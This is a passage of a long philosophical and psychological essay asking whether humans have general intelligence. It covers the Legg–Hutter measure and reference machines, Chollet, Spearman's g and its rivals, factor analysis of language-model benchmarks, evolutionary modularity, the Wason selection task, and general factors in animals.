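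An algorithm could beat a person on this measure without being able to hold a conversation, because environments that take longer to describe get much less weight. An environment that takes 100 bits more to describe than another counts for about 10^30 times less. If it takes a long program to describe a hospital or a courtroom, being a good doctor or lawyer adds almost nothing to a person's score, even though people cite such achievements when they call humans general.

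*Universal* success also differs from success on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better here than AIXI because they start with considerable knowledge of our environment. AIXI would be unsafe to ride with the first time it drove a car, for example. People are also born with such knowledge, in the form of expectations about objects, space and other people. Legg and Hutter's measure counts this knowledge only to the extent that it improves performance across the weighted range of environments.

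*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify those weights. That justification does have a gap, because even if simple hypotheses are usually the best guide to our world, it doesn't follow that success in a simple, uninhabited world should count for more than success in the complicated one we live in.

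### Changing the reference machine

Even if simpler environments should count for more, how simple each one is depends on the programming language used to describe it. A task that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs describing the environments, determines the language.

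Much can depend on the choice of reference machine, as in a case with two agents and only two environments, a maze and a number game. Agent A is good at mazes and agent B at number games. On one reference machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the number game takes 6. Another machine has a built-in command for number games but none for mazes, so the maze takes 6 bits and the number game takes 3.

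| | Maze | Number game | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 0.9 | 0.2 | | |
| Reward for B | 0.4 | 0.8 | | |
| Weights on machine 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 | **0.116** | 0.063 |
| Weights on machine 2 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.039 | **0.106** |

Neither agent has changed, but A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change the ranking. They argue that the change is limited because any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to the complexity of any environment. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit difference changed each weight in the table by a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the ranking, and a 100-bit translator could change some weights by a factor of about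 10^30. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if everyone uses a simple reference machine, but they say nobody has found an elegant way to decide which machines are simple.

Later results have made the problem look worse. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, because it depends on the choice of machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically. One makes it stick to almost any fixed plan as long as the plan's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. Another stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

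Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the reference machine treats the opening bits of each program as instructions for swapping them at particular steps. Each environment then has a version for every possible pattern of swaps, all with equal weight. Whatever the agent gains by pressing the left button in one version, it loses in another. If it cares only about rewards during those steps, every way of behaving is equally good. The no-free-lunch result therefore returns, even though the reference machine is a legitimate universal machine.

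These machines are contrived, but they show that universality alone doesn't pick out a neutral weighting, so the choice has to rest on something else. Kenny Easwaran made a similar point in his comment at Daily Nous, noting that Legg and Hutter's best agent is best on average only under one probability distribution over problems. Some philosophers think there is an objectively correct distribution. Easwaran finds it implausible that, without one, anything could be a universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

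### Starting from the human range

Chollet gives up neutrality and openly uses humans as the reference. Two years after his essay, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he acknowledged that the no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, an assumption that would not fit the problems that matter in our universe. He now argued from evidence about people and concluded that human intelligence is general only within a limited scope.

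Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well in one athletic test tend to do well in others, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general. Human bodies can also do far more than they evolved to do, including climbing Everest and swimming the Channel, but they would be useless on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. He thinks the mind is similar. People can learn the piano and linear algebra, but they are poor at planning more than a few years ahead or multiplying 10-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

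His most telling example is a puzzle about routes. Given a small number of points on a map, people can find a nearly shortest route through them all, and the time they need grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Asked for the *longest* route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule of going for the farthest point. The two puzzles take almost the same number of words to state, so a weighting by simplicity should give them almost equal weight. Yet people do much better at finding short routes. Only that task resembles navigation, which mattered in evolution.

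Chollet defines intelligence relative to a *scope*, the range of tasks under consideration. Within that scope, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree. He considers the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and thinks human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale for this reason, and calls a human frame of reference both necessary and legitimate.

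That is a sensible way to build a test, but it can't show that humans are general. If the list of tasks consists of what people can do and care about, people will cover it no matter what else they can't do. We can still use Chollet's definition to compare systems on that list, for example to find which of two learns the tasks from less experience, but not to find whether the human list is longer than an octopus's.

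Yet Chollet does compare scopes when he says that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped their evolution, and that engineers might one day build systems with a broader scope than ours. These comparisons don't require a view about which tasks are more valuable if the broader scope includes everything in the narrower one. A system that learned everything people can learn, just as efficiently, and could also pack shapes in four dimensions would be more general than a person. The difficulty arises only when each can do something the other can't.

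### Comparisons that hold on every plausible weighting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this difficulty is so common that no single scale of intelligence can be right. Like Legg and Hutter, they take general intelligence to be success at many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they think it varies by degree along a vast number of dimensions. To turn it into one number, a theorist would have to divide all cognitive tasks into types, weight each type by importance, measure performance on each, and choose a formula for combining the results. The formula might, for instance, penalise a complete failure at something important however good the other scores were. Each step allows many reasonable choices, so if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give it a very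 different score.

Their examples make the human choice of tasks look parochial. People can't detect electrical fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Most of the universe, from the deep sea to the centre of a star, would quickly put an end to nearly all human plans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard for general intelligence, since presumably they have it too, despite being bad at spelling. They think that attempts to escape this bias with a properly weighted list of tasks are either hopeless or liable to produce many different lists, all equally arbitrary. (They also draw lessons for testing AI systems, and question whether there is any unified ability behind human performance, as the *g* factor in intelligence testing might suggest.)

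Some comparisons hold even without a single correct weighting. Two judges may disagree about how much running and swimming should count towards fitness and still agree that one athlete is fitter than another, if she is better at both. Similarly, an agent that earned 0.95 in the maze and 0.85 in the number game would beat both A and B on either reference machine, and on any other. A comparison can also hold across a wide range of weightings when each side is better at something. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a chess program gets full marks at chess and nothing on the other 99, while a person gets nothing at chess and half marks on all the rest. The program has the higher weighted average only if chess carries more than a third of the total weight.

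Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness." So their argument rules out a definitive score for generality but still allows some rankings.

The word "plausible" is essential, because without it no mind would come out ahead. For any fixed way of behaving, some possible environment gives full reward for exactly that behaviour and none for anything else. If that environment gets all the weight, even a foolish agent that behaves that way beats a brilliant one that doesn't. Leike and Hutter used this kind of fact to show that when all computable environments count, every way of behaving is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has this property, but the later result shows that the property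 doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

Someone who denies that there is a neutral measure can reply that deciding which weightings are plausible just brings human preferences back in. This reply is weak in the case of the chess program, because a weighting that puts more than a third of the total on one task out of a hundred is a poor measure of *breadth*, whoever chose it and whichever task it favours. A non-human judge could reject that weighting for the same reason.

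The reply is stronger against the number 100. Chess could count as one task, or as thousands if each opening and endgame counted separately, which would make a chess program look very broad. One way to prevent this is to treat tasks as different only when learning one brings little improvement at the other. That would combine most of chess into a single task, but which tasks combine depends partly on the learner. For a person, recognising a face and recognising a voice may draw on different abilities, while a machine might learn both with the same method. Counting tasks therefore can't be wholly independent of the minds that perform them. Rankings are most reliable when they hold under any reasonable way of counting.

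Easwaran comments that humans are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably more general than most bacteria, plants and many animals. But he thinks some animals, along with corporations, governments, Wikipedia and some neural networks, are too different from people for either side to be more general. This partial ordering supports the claim that humans are more general than a great many things. That is a weaker claim than that humans have general intelligence, because nothing in the ordering marks the point at which a mind becomes general.

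Chilson and Schwitzgebel judged in February 2026 that chatbots were arguably still considerably narrower than humans, but added that this depends on how one divides up environments, domains and tasks. An LLM will look much more general if each academic subject counts as a separate task than if all of them count as answering questions in text, while cooking, climbing a tree and comforting a child count as three tasks.

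## Do intelligence tests show that people have one general ability?

Whether two tasks draw on one ability or two is partly a factual question about people. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century by giving the same people several mental tests, and have found that those who do well on one usually do well on the others. Many psychologists explain this by a single general ability. If they are right, it is wrong to deny that human intelligence is unified.

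### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked on six measures. Four were school subjects, with the rankings adjusted for age. The other two were musical ability and hearing. He tested hearing by playing 48 pairs of notes and having each boy write down which was higher.

Spearman then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no such relation, and a negative correlation means people who do better on one tend to do worse on the other. All 15 correlations were positive. Music correlated more strongly with Classics (Latin and Greek) than with telling notes apart.

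| | Correlation with Classics | Correlation with music | Weight on a single factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | | 0.65 |

The weights in the last column come from factor analysis, a method that grew out of Spearman's work. It assumes that each boy has more or less of an unobserved quantity, called the factor, and gives each subject a weight for how closely it follows the factor. The best weights are those for which the product of each pair of subjects' weights comes closest, overall, to the observed correlation between the two subjects. For example, French has a weight of 0.88 and music 0.65. Their product is 0.57, which is the correlation Spearman found between them. The six weights reproduce all 15 correlations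 to within 0.06.

Psychologists call this factor *g*. It accounts for 92% of the differences between the boys in Classics, 42% in music and 63% on average across the subjects. Each subject's percentage is the square of its weight.

In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham reanalysed 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. A single factor emerged from 71 of them. Of the other 26, 23 produced several factors, but these correlated with one another and yielded a single higher-level factor. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the differences in scores, about as much as in Western samples. This is strong evidence that the positive correlations between tests aren't peculiar to Western schooling. But Fradera points out in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* (2018) that finding one factor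 in every data set doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time.

Spearman himself concluded that different kinds of intellectual activity share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for many functions instead of one, the possibility raised by those who deny that intelligence is a single ability.

### Thomson's many small processes

Godfrey Thomson, who disputed Spearman's interpretation for decades, realised in 1914 that the correlations did not require a general ability. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived his alternative, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes.

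Suppose there are 1,000 such processes, and how well one works in a person is unrelated to how well any other works. Two tests each draw on a random 300 of them. On average, 30% of the first test's processes, or 90, will also be in the second. People in whom those 90 work well will tend to do better on both tests. If each process contributes one unit of variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ), each test has a variance of 300, of which 90 comes from the shared processes. The correlation between the tests is therefore about 90/300, or 0.3, even though no process is involved in everything and no general ability exists.

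If the tests draw on different shares of the processes, *p* and *q*, the correlation is about √*p* × √*q*. A test that uses 81% of them and a test that uses 36% would correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Factor analysis yields a single factor when each test can be given one weight and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their weights. These correlations fit that pattern, so a psychologist who analysed a set of such tests would find a single factor. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works.

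Thomson's model also has problems. If *g* accounts for about 46% of the differences in scores on a typical test, then under the model it must draw on about 46% of all the processes, which seems a lot for a test of vocabulary or of copying symbols quickly. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, report these objections but doubt that the evidence for them is solid.

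Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, also objects that Thomson explicitly declined to claim that his model described how the mind physically works, and that the model merely restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. The two models do make the same predictions about test scores, so test scores can't show which is right. But in Thomson's model, a person's *g* is roughly a count of how many processes work well. The count is a fact about the person, but nothing in the person's head needs to correspond to it except the many separate processes.

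### Abilities that help one another, and processes that overlap

Abilities might also correlate because each helps the others grow. Han van der Maas and co-authors proposed this explanation, called mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). For example, a larger vocabulary makes arguments easier to follow, and practice in following arguments makes it easier to work out what new words mean.

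In the model, each ability has a limit that depends on genes and environment, but the other abilities can raise it above that limit. Suppose a person has two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's final level. Anna's limit is 96 for both, while Ben's is 96 for vocabulary and 120 for reasoning.

| | Limits (vocabulary, reasoning) | Levels reached (vocabulary, reasoning) |
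|---|---|---|
| Anna | 96, 96 | 120, 120 |
| Ben | 96, 120 | 125, 145 |

Ben ends up with the larger vocabulary only because he reasons better. In a population where the limits for the two abilities vary equally and are uncorrelated, the levels people reach would correlate at about 0.38. Van der Maas and colleagues note that when many abilities all help one another equally, the correlations are exactly those that a single factor with equal weights would produce.

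Mutualism predicts how people change, so researchers can test it by following them over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out better at reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than two rival theories, including one based on *g*. This is better evidence than more correlations would be, but the study covers only two abilities, at an age when most of the correlation between them may already exist. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argues that *g* is stable from about age three, too early for mutualism to have produced it. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have replied that his main premise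 is mistaken.

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, offer a third explanation. Like Thomson, they think test scores correlate because the tests share processes, but they don't think the sharing is random. Every test draws on some general processes, mostly executive ones such as directing attention and keeping information in mind, and on others specific to words, shapes or numbers. Scores on a word puzzle and a shape puzzle correlate because both require keeping several things in mind. Scores on two word puzzles correlate more strongly because the puzzles also share verbal processes. The theory therefore explains why similar tests form clusters, which purely random sharing would not produce.

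Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) say in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* that process overlap theory implies there is no such thing as general cognitive ability. That may be slightly too strong, because although the theory has no single ability behind all the scores, it does include processes that people use in nearly every test. It therefore doesn't support the view that the mind consists of entirely separate compartments.

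Van der Maas and colleagues explain the difference between *g* and these alternatives by comparing a set of cheap thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers roughly agree because the temperature affects them all. An index summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to prosper. In the usual view, *g* is like the temperature, while in all three alternatives it is more like the index. Kovacs and Conway (2019) accordingly call IQ an index of specific abilities. After a century of research, psychologists still haven't agreed whether the "temperature" would be mental speed, working memory, brain size or something else.

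*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests a compromise in which *g* is a composite in biology but probably a real common cause in psychology. The two claims can both be true. A car's acceleration depends on its engine, gears, tyres and weight, but it is still a single property that helps to explain how the car does in many different races. But anyone who defends a unified human intelligence this way concedes that it may consist of many things in the brain.

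### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the idea of one general intelligence in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, and one each for understanding other people and oneself. He relied less on test scores than on cases of brain damage that impaired one ability and spared others, and on prodigies and people with a single outstanding talent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite him to support their doubt that general intelligence is a "robustly real phenomenon".

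If by "separate" Gardner meant uncorrelated, Spearman's table would already count against his theory, because the boys who were good at music tended to be good at Latin. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory more directly. They gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's intelligences, which by then included an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. They found a large general factor, which correlated strongly with tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding other people, and less with tests of music, bodily skill and self-understanding. Gardner objected that such tests rely heavily on linguistic and logical skill, even when they are meant to measure something else. That may be so, but he then needs other tests on which scores for the different intelligences vary largely independently. Without such tests, it is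 hard to see what scores could count against his theory.

The evidence from brain damage is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't conflict with the correlations. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but someone can still lose an arm and keep both legs. Spearman knew that the best musician at the school was far from the top academically, and replied that a correlation is only a tendency. The correlations therefore count against Gardner's theory if it says that the intelligences vary independently from person to person, but not if it says only that they work by different mechanisms.

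### Turning a statistic into a thing

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), accused Spearman and his followers of *reifying* intelligence, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He pointed out that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over the same years. They would therefore correlate strongly, and a single factor would account for nearly all of the variation, but nobody would conclude that the factor was a real thing they had in common.

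In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus makes this objection to Chen and colleagues' Comment. He thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing, and that this leads to "all sorts of confusions". The objection has limited force against the Comment, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by breadth and depth and don't appeal to *g*. It applies better to anyone who cites IQ research as proof that humans have general intelligence in that sense.

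Gould's example shows that a factor need not correspond to a real thing, but some do, as with the thermometers. Test scores also correlate among people of the same age tested at about the same time, so the passage of time can't explain the correlation. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* adds that *g* predicts academic achievement, income and longevity. These findings make *g* useful and hard to dismiss as a product of the arithmetic, but they don't show that it is a cause, because an economic index can also predict well without causing what it predicts.

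Some critics dispute what intelligence tests measure. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that the tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus classes that people a few hundred years ago could not have passed, but he does not think this necessarily makes them more intelligent.

### What people share

The correlations describe how people differ, but the assumption that humans have general intelligence is about what they have in common. If everyone had exactly the same mind, and so got the same scores as everyone else, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no *g*. But people would still have the same broad ability to learn languages, do mathematics and plan journeys.

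A strong general factor can also appear without any general ability. Suppose 100 toys each contained three unrelated programs, for chess, spelling and arithmetic, and differed only in processor speed. The faster toys would do better on every timed test, and one factor would account for nearly all the differences in scores, even though each toy had only three narrow programs.

Conversely, scores can correlate negatively even when a single ability produces them all. If 100 students were equally good at learning any subject, and each divided 1,000 hours of study between law and music, those who spent more time on law would know less about music. An examiner who saw only their marks might conclude that people with a talent for law tend to lack one for music, even though every student had used the same learning ability for both.

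Van der Maas and colleagues trace many mistakes in psychology to confusing how minds work with why people differ. Differences in practice may largely explain why some people play chess better than others, but they explain almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, they say, a single factor in test scores does not imply that the brain contains a single module for general intelligence.

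*g* does not measure breadth either. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) mentions evidence of a general factor in mice. If such a factor were enough for general intelligence, mice would have general intelligence too, but most people who call humans generally intelligent mean something that mice lack.

The positive correlations rule out the view that each person's abilities are a random assortment, in which being good at one thing doesn't predict being good at others. They also make it unlikely that being talented in one area usually makes people worse at others. But they don't test Alison Gopnik's version of this trade-off, which is between abilities suited to different stages of life, because psychologists normally remove age differences before calculating *g*, as Spearman did with his school rankings. The correlations are equally compatible with one mechanism, with hundreds,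 and with a few general processes that work alongside many specialized ones. To choose between these explanations, researchers need evidence about what happens inside a person, such as whether improving one ability improves another.

### A general factor in AI scores

Several researchers have applied factor analysis to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a figure of 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also describes one general factor, but with some correlations between similar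 benchmarks that the factor doesn't explain. It cites another study that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

These figures are higher than those for people, partly because the models differ so much in age. Newer models tend to be better at everything, just as ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds on every test. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the differences among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, this fell to 77%. The remaining factor could reflect a common way of processing information, but it could also reflect overlapping training data or AI companies' efforts to do well on the same well-known benchmarks.

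Krakauer also argues that AI is moving away from a single general intelligence and towards many kinds of specialisation. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Even with more models, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the differences between the best models shrink as they approach full marks, which weakens the correlations. If every model got full marks on everything, there would be no general factor, although each model would be at least as good at every task as earlier models.

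His other evidence for specialisation is that once he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. But the benchmarks have nearly equal weights on that factor, so each model's remaining scores add up to almost zero, and positive scores on some benchmarks must be offset by negative scores on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs may still mean something, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do basic arithmetic and coding.

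## Did evolution give humans a general-purpose mind or many special ones?

Test scores can't show whether one mechanism or many produce human abilities. Evolutionary psychologists instead ask what kinds of mechanism natural selection could have built, and many think it built a large collection of specialised ones. The anthropologist Donald Symons summarised the argument in 1992 by saying that there is no general problem solver because there is no general problem. Animals have to find food, choose mates and pick places to live, and Symons thought one mechanism could not do all of this, just as one organ could not pump blood, digest food and nourish an embryo.

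Goldfeder and colleagues also say that evolution specialised humans for survival, but they are describing which tasks people can do. Symons is describing mental mechanisms, so his argument supports the view that the mind is not unified.

### Why selection might favour specialists

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can build mechanisms only for problems that keep recurring, because a feature spreads through a species only if it helps its bearers or their relatives to reproduce over many generations. They give two main reasons why a specialised mechanism should solve such problems better than a general one.

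One of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments is that success means different things in different parts of life. Suppose an engineer designed a woman whose only standards were those for choosing nutritious food: taste, smell and effect on digestion. When she looked for a mate, she would pick a goat cheese pizza or a giant chocolate bar. Experience couldn't correct her, because an organism can't learn from its environment what counts as success. They conclude that the mind needs a separate program for every domain with its own standard, and they think there are hundreds or even thousands.

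The other reason is that possibilities multiply. A creature with ten options at each step has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. If built-in knowledge rules out all but two options each time, 1,024 sequences remain. Babies seem to start with knowledge of this kind. At two and a half months, they already show surprise when one solid object appears to pass through another.

Neither reason is enough to show that the mind is made of specialists. The first shows that people need many goals, but one method of reasoning can serve many goals, as when someone uses the same map to find a restaurant and a date's front door. The second shows that a learner needs built-in expectations, which the no-free-lunch theorem also implies, but some useful expectations are very broad. For example, the assumption that causes come before their effects helps in learning about food, weather and people.

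### The selection task

The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which ones must you turn over to check whether they break the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

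*Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that only 5–30% of people answer correctly when a rule merely describes something, even something as familiar as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". The figure rises to 65–80% when the rule sets the terms of an exchange and breaking it means cheating. People do equally well with unfamiliar exchanges, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root".

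Leda Cosmides set out her explanation in *The logic of social exchange* (1989). Trading favours benefits people only if they can avoid partners who take without giving, so selection should have produced a mechanism for detecting cheats. Such a mechanism would pick out anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement, whether or not that person had logically violated the rule. In the tattoo example, only a person who gets the tattoo and receives no cassava root logically violates the rule. Given rules of this form, people tend to look instead for someone who took the root without getting the tattoo.

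Critics have offered simpler explanations. *A cheater-detection module?*, a critique of this research, points out that people usually fail with rules of the form "if P, then Q" and succeed with "if P, then *must* Q", so reasoning about obligations in general might explain the difference. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested that obligations are easier because people take the rule for granted and only have to check whether anyone has failed to do what it requires. A descriptive rule may be false, so testing it means thinking about the whole conditional.

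The other explanation, which Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 1995, is that people turn over whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the rule. They argued that stories about cheating simply bring violations to mind. They told volunteers about a machine that had been printing the wrong letter on the back of cards with a 6 on the front. After repairing it, the manager said that if a card had a 6 on the front, it had an E on the back. More than half the volunteers chose the right cards, although the rule only described the cards and nobody could cheat. In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and Girotto later questioned whether the task should be used as evidence for a cheater-detection mechanism.

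Cosmides and colleagues designed their 2010 experiments to rule out the explanation based on obligation. In one, students read that a tribe's law required people to tie a red volcanic rock around their ankle if they did a certain thing. In another, the rule was that pupils assigned to a good school had to live in the town that paid for it, and students checked whether the volunteers handling the paperwork had broken it. Every rule imposed a condition on some action, but the possible motive for breaking it varied.

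| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rock required for going out at night | 80% |
| Rock required for staying home at night | 52% |
| Rock required for taking out the garbage | 44% |
| School volunteers might cheat to help their own children | 68% |
| School volunteers might break the rule to embarrass their boss | 45% |
| School volunteers might break the rule by mistake | 27% |

If people were simply good at reasoning about obligations, they should have done about equally well every time. The last row also counts against the simplest version of the relevance explanation, since that story also included a warning about violations. But 44% and 52% are well above the usual scores for descriptive rules, which suggests that an obligation helps even when people gain little by breaking it. Cosmides and colleagues could reply that some students still read those rules as exchanges. The groups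 were also small, with 25 students for each version of the rock rule.

Performance on the garbage rule rose to 72% when the rock in the story protected people from a hazard. Nobody is cheating in that version, so Cosmides and colleagues propose a second mechanism, for precautions. A critic could say instead that people are good at spotting any violation that matters to someone. The best evidence for two mechanisms comes from a patient with brain damage who reasoned much worse about exchanges than about precautions, but one patient isn't enough to settle the question.

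Even if people have a mechanism for catching cheats, it doesn't follow that the rest of the mind works the same way. Cosmides and colleagues themselves accept that people also have some general-purpose reasoning tools.

### Fodor's objection and Carruthers's reply

Fodor did as much as anyone to make the idea of mental modules respectable, but he thought modules explained only part of the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he described a module as a fast, automatic system that handles one kind of input and can use only a limited store of information. Optical illusions are the standard example. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use that knowledge.

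Fodor thought that forming beliefs was different because any fact might turn out to be relevant to any question. In 1980, for example, researchers who had measured the amount of iridium, a rare metal, in thin layers of clay proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Nobody designing a module for thinking about dinosaurs would have given it access to facts about iridium. People also judge how well a new belief fits with everything else they believe, and whether it makes their beliefs as a whole simpler. A system that can consult only a fixed part of what a person knows can't make these judgments or draw on whatever facts turn out to be relevant.

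Fodor thought it was a mystery how any mechanical process could find the few relevant facts among all of a person's beliefs without searching them all. His argument also relies heavily on the example of science, where discoveries take years and many people. The iridium research needed a physicist, a geologist and two chemists. Individuals often overlook relevant facts they already know, as one would expect if each mental mechanism had limited access to the information in the others.

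The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) that modules can produce flexible thought by working together. On his account, the language system can combine the output of different modules into a single sentence. When a person silently rehearses that sentence, the other modules process it and provide material for the next one. This allows a thought about reptiles to reach whatever system deals with metals, without a general-purpose reasoning system directing the process.

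An experiment published in 1999 seemed to support him. Researchers hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then spun volunteers around until they lost their bearings. To tell the correct corner from the one diagonally opposite, the volunteers had to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. Adults normally managed this, but those who had to repeat a stream of speech while searching did much worse, which suggested that they needed language to combine the two facts. Later researchers found that adults could repeat speech and still find the correct corner if they had clearer instructions, and that some fish can combine colour with shape. Language may help people combine information, but it can't be the only way to do so.

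Carruthers's modules are also much looser than Fodor's. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that he regards most modules as specialised learning systems and allows for central control over them. They think such a theory is entirely compatible with general intelligence, and that much of the argument over modules arises because people use the word differently. This seems right, because if information from any part of the mind can reach any other, the mind as a whole has the flexibility Fodor described, even if no single part does. But Carruthers still has to explain how the relevant module picks out the relevant fact.

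### General ability in other animals

If evolution could produce only specialized mental abilities, other animals should have no general ones. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers gave many members of one species various tasks and looked for a general factor like the *g* found in people. In mice, this factor usually accounted for 30–40% of the differences in performance. Mice that scored high on it were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by eliminating the alternatives, and training the working memory of mice raised their scores on the factor.

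The results for our closest relatives are less clear. In one study, researchers gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a set of tests about objects and other individuals, and found no single general factor in either group. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees a slightly different version of the tests and did find one. Since the first study found no general factor in children either, its result for chimpanzees may be due more to the tests than to the animals. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), one of many commentaries on the review, criticizes it for relying heavily on mammals and neglecting substantial evidence from birds.

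Other commentators reject the whole inference. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, say that Burkart and colleagues confuse how a mental process works with how scores vary between individuals. They call general intelligence a statistical abstraction that can't have evolved as a trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Rosalind Arden does not oppose such research, and had herself found a general factor in 68 border collies.

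The objection is sound if the correlations are the only evidence, for the same reasons as in people. The experiments on training and reasoning are better evidence because they show that improving one ability can improve others and that the factor predicts performance on new kinds of problem. They make it unlikely that a mouse's mind consists only of separate abilities that don't affect one another.

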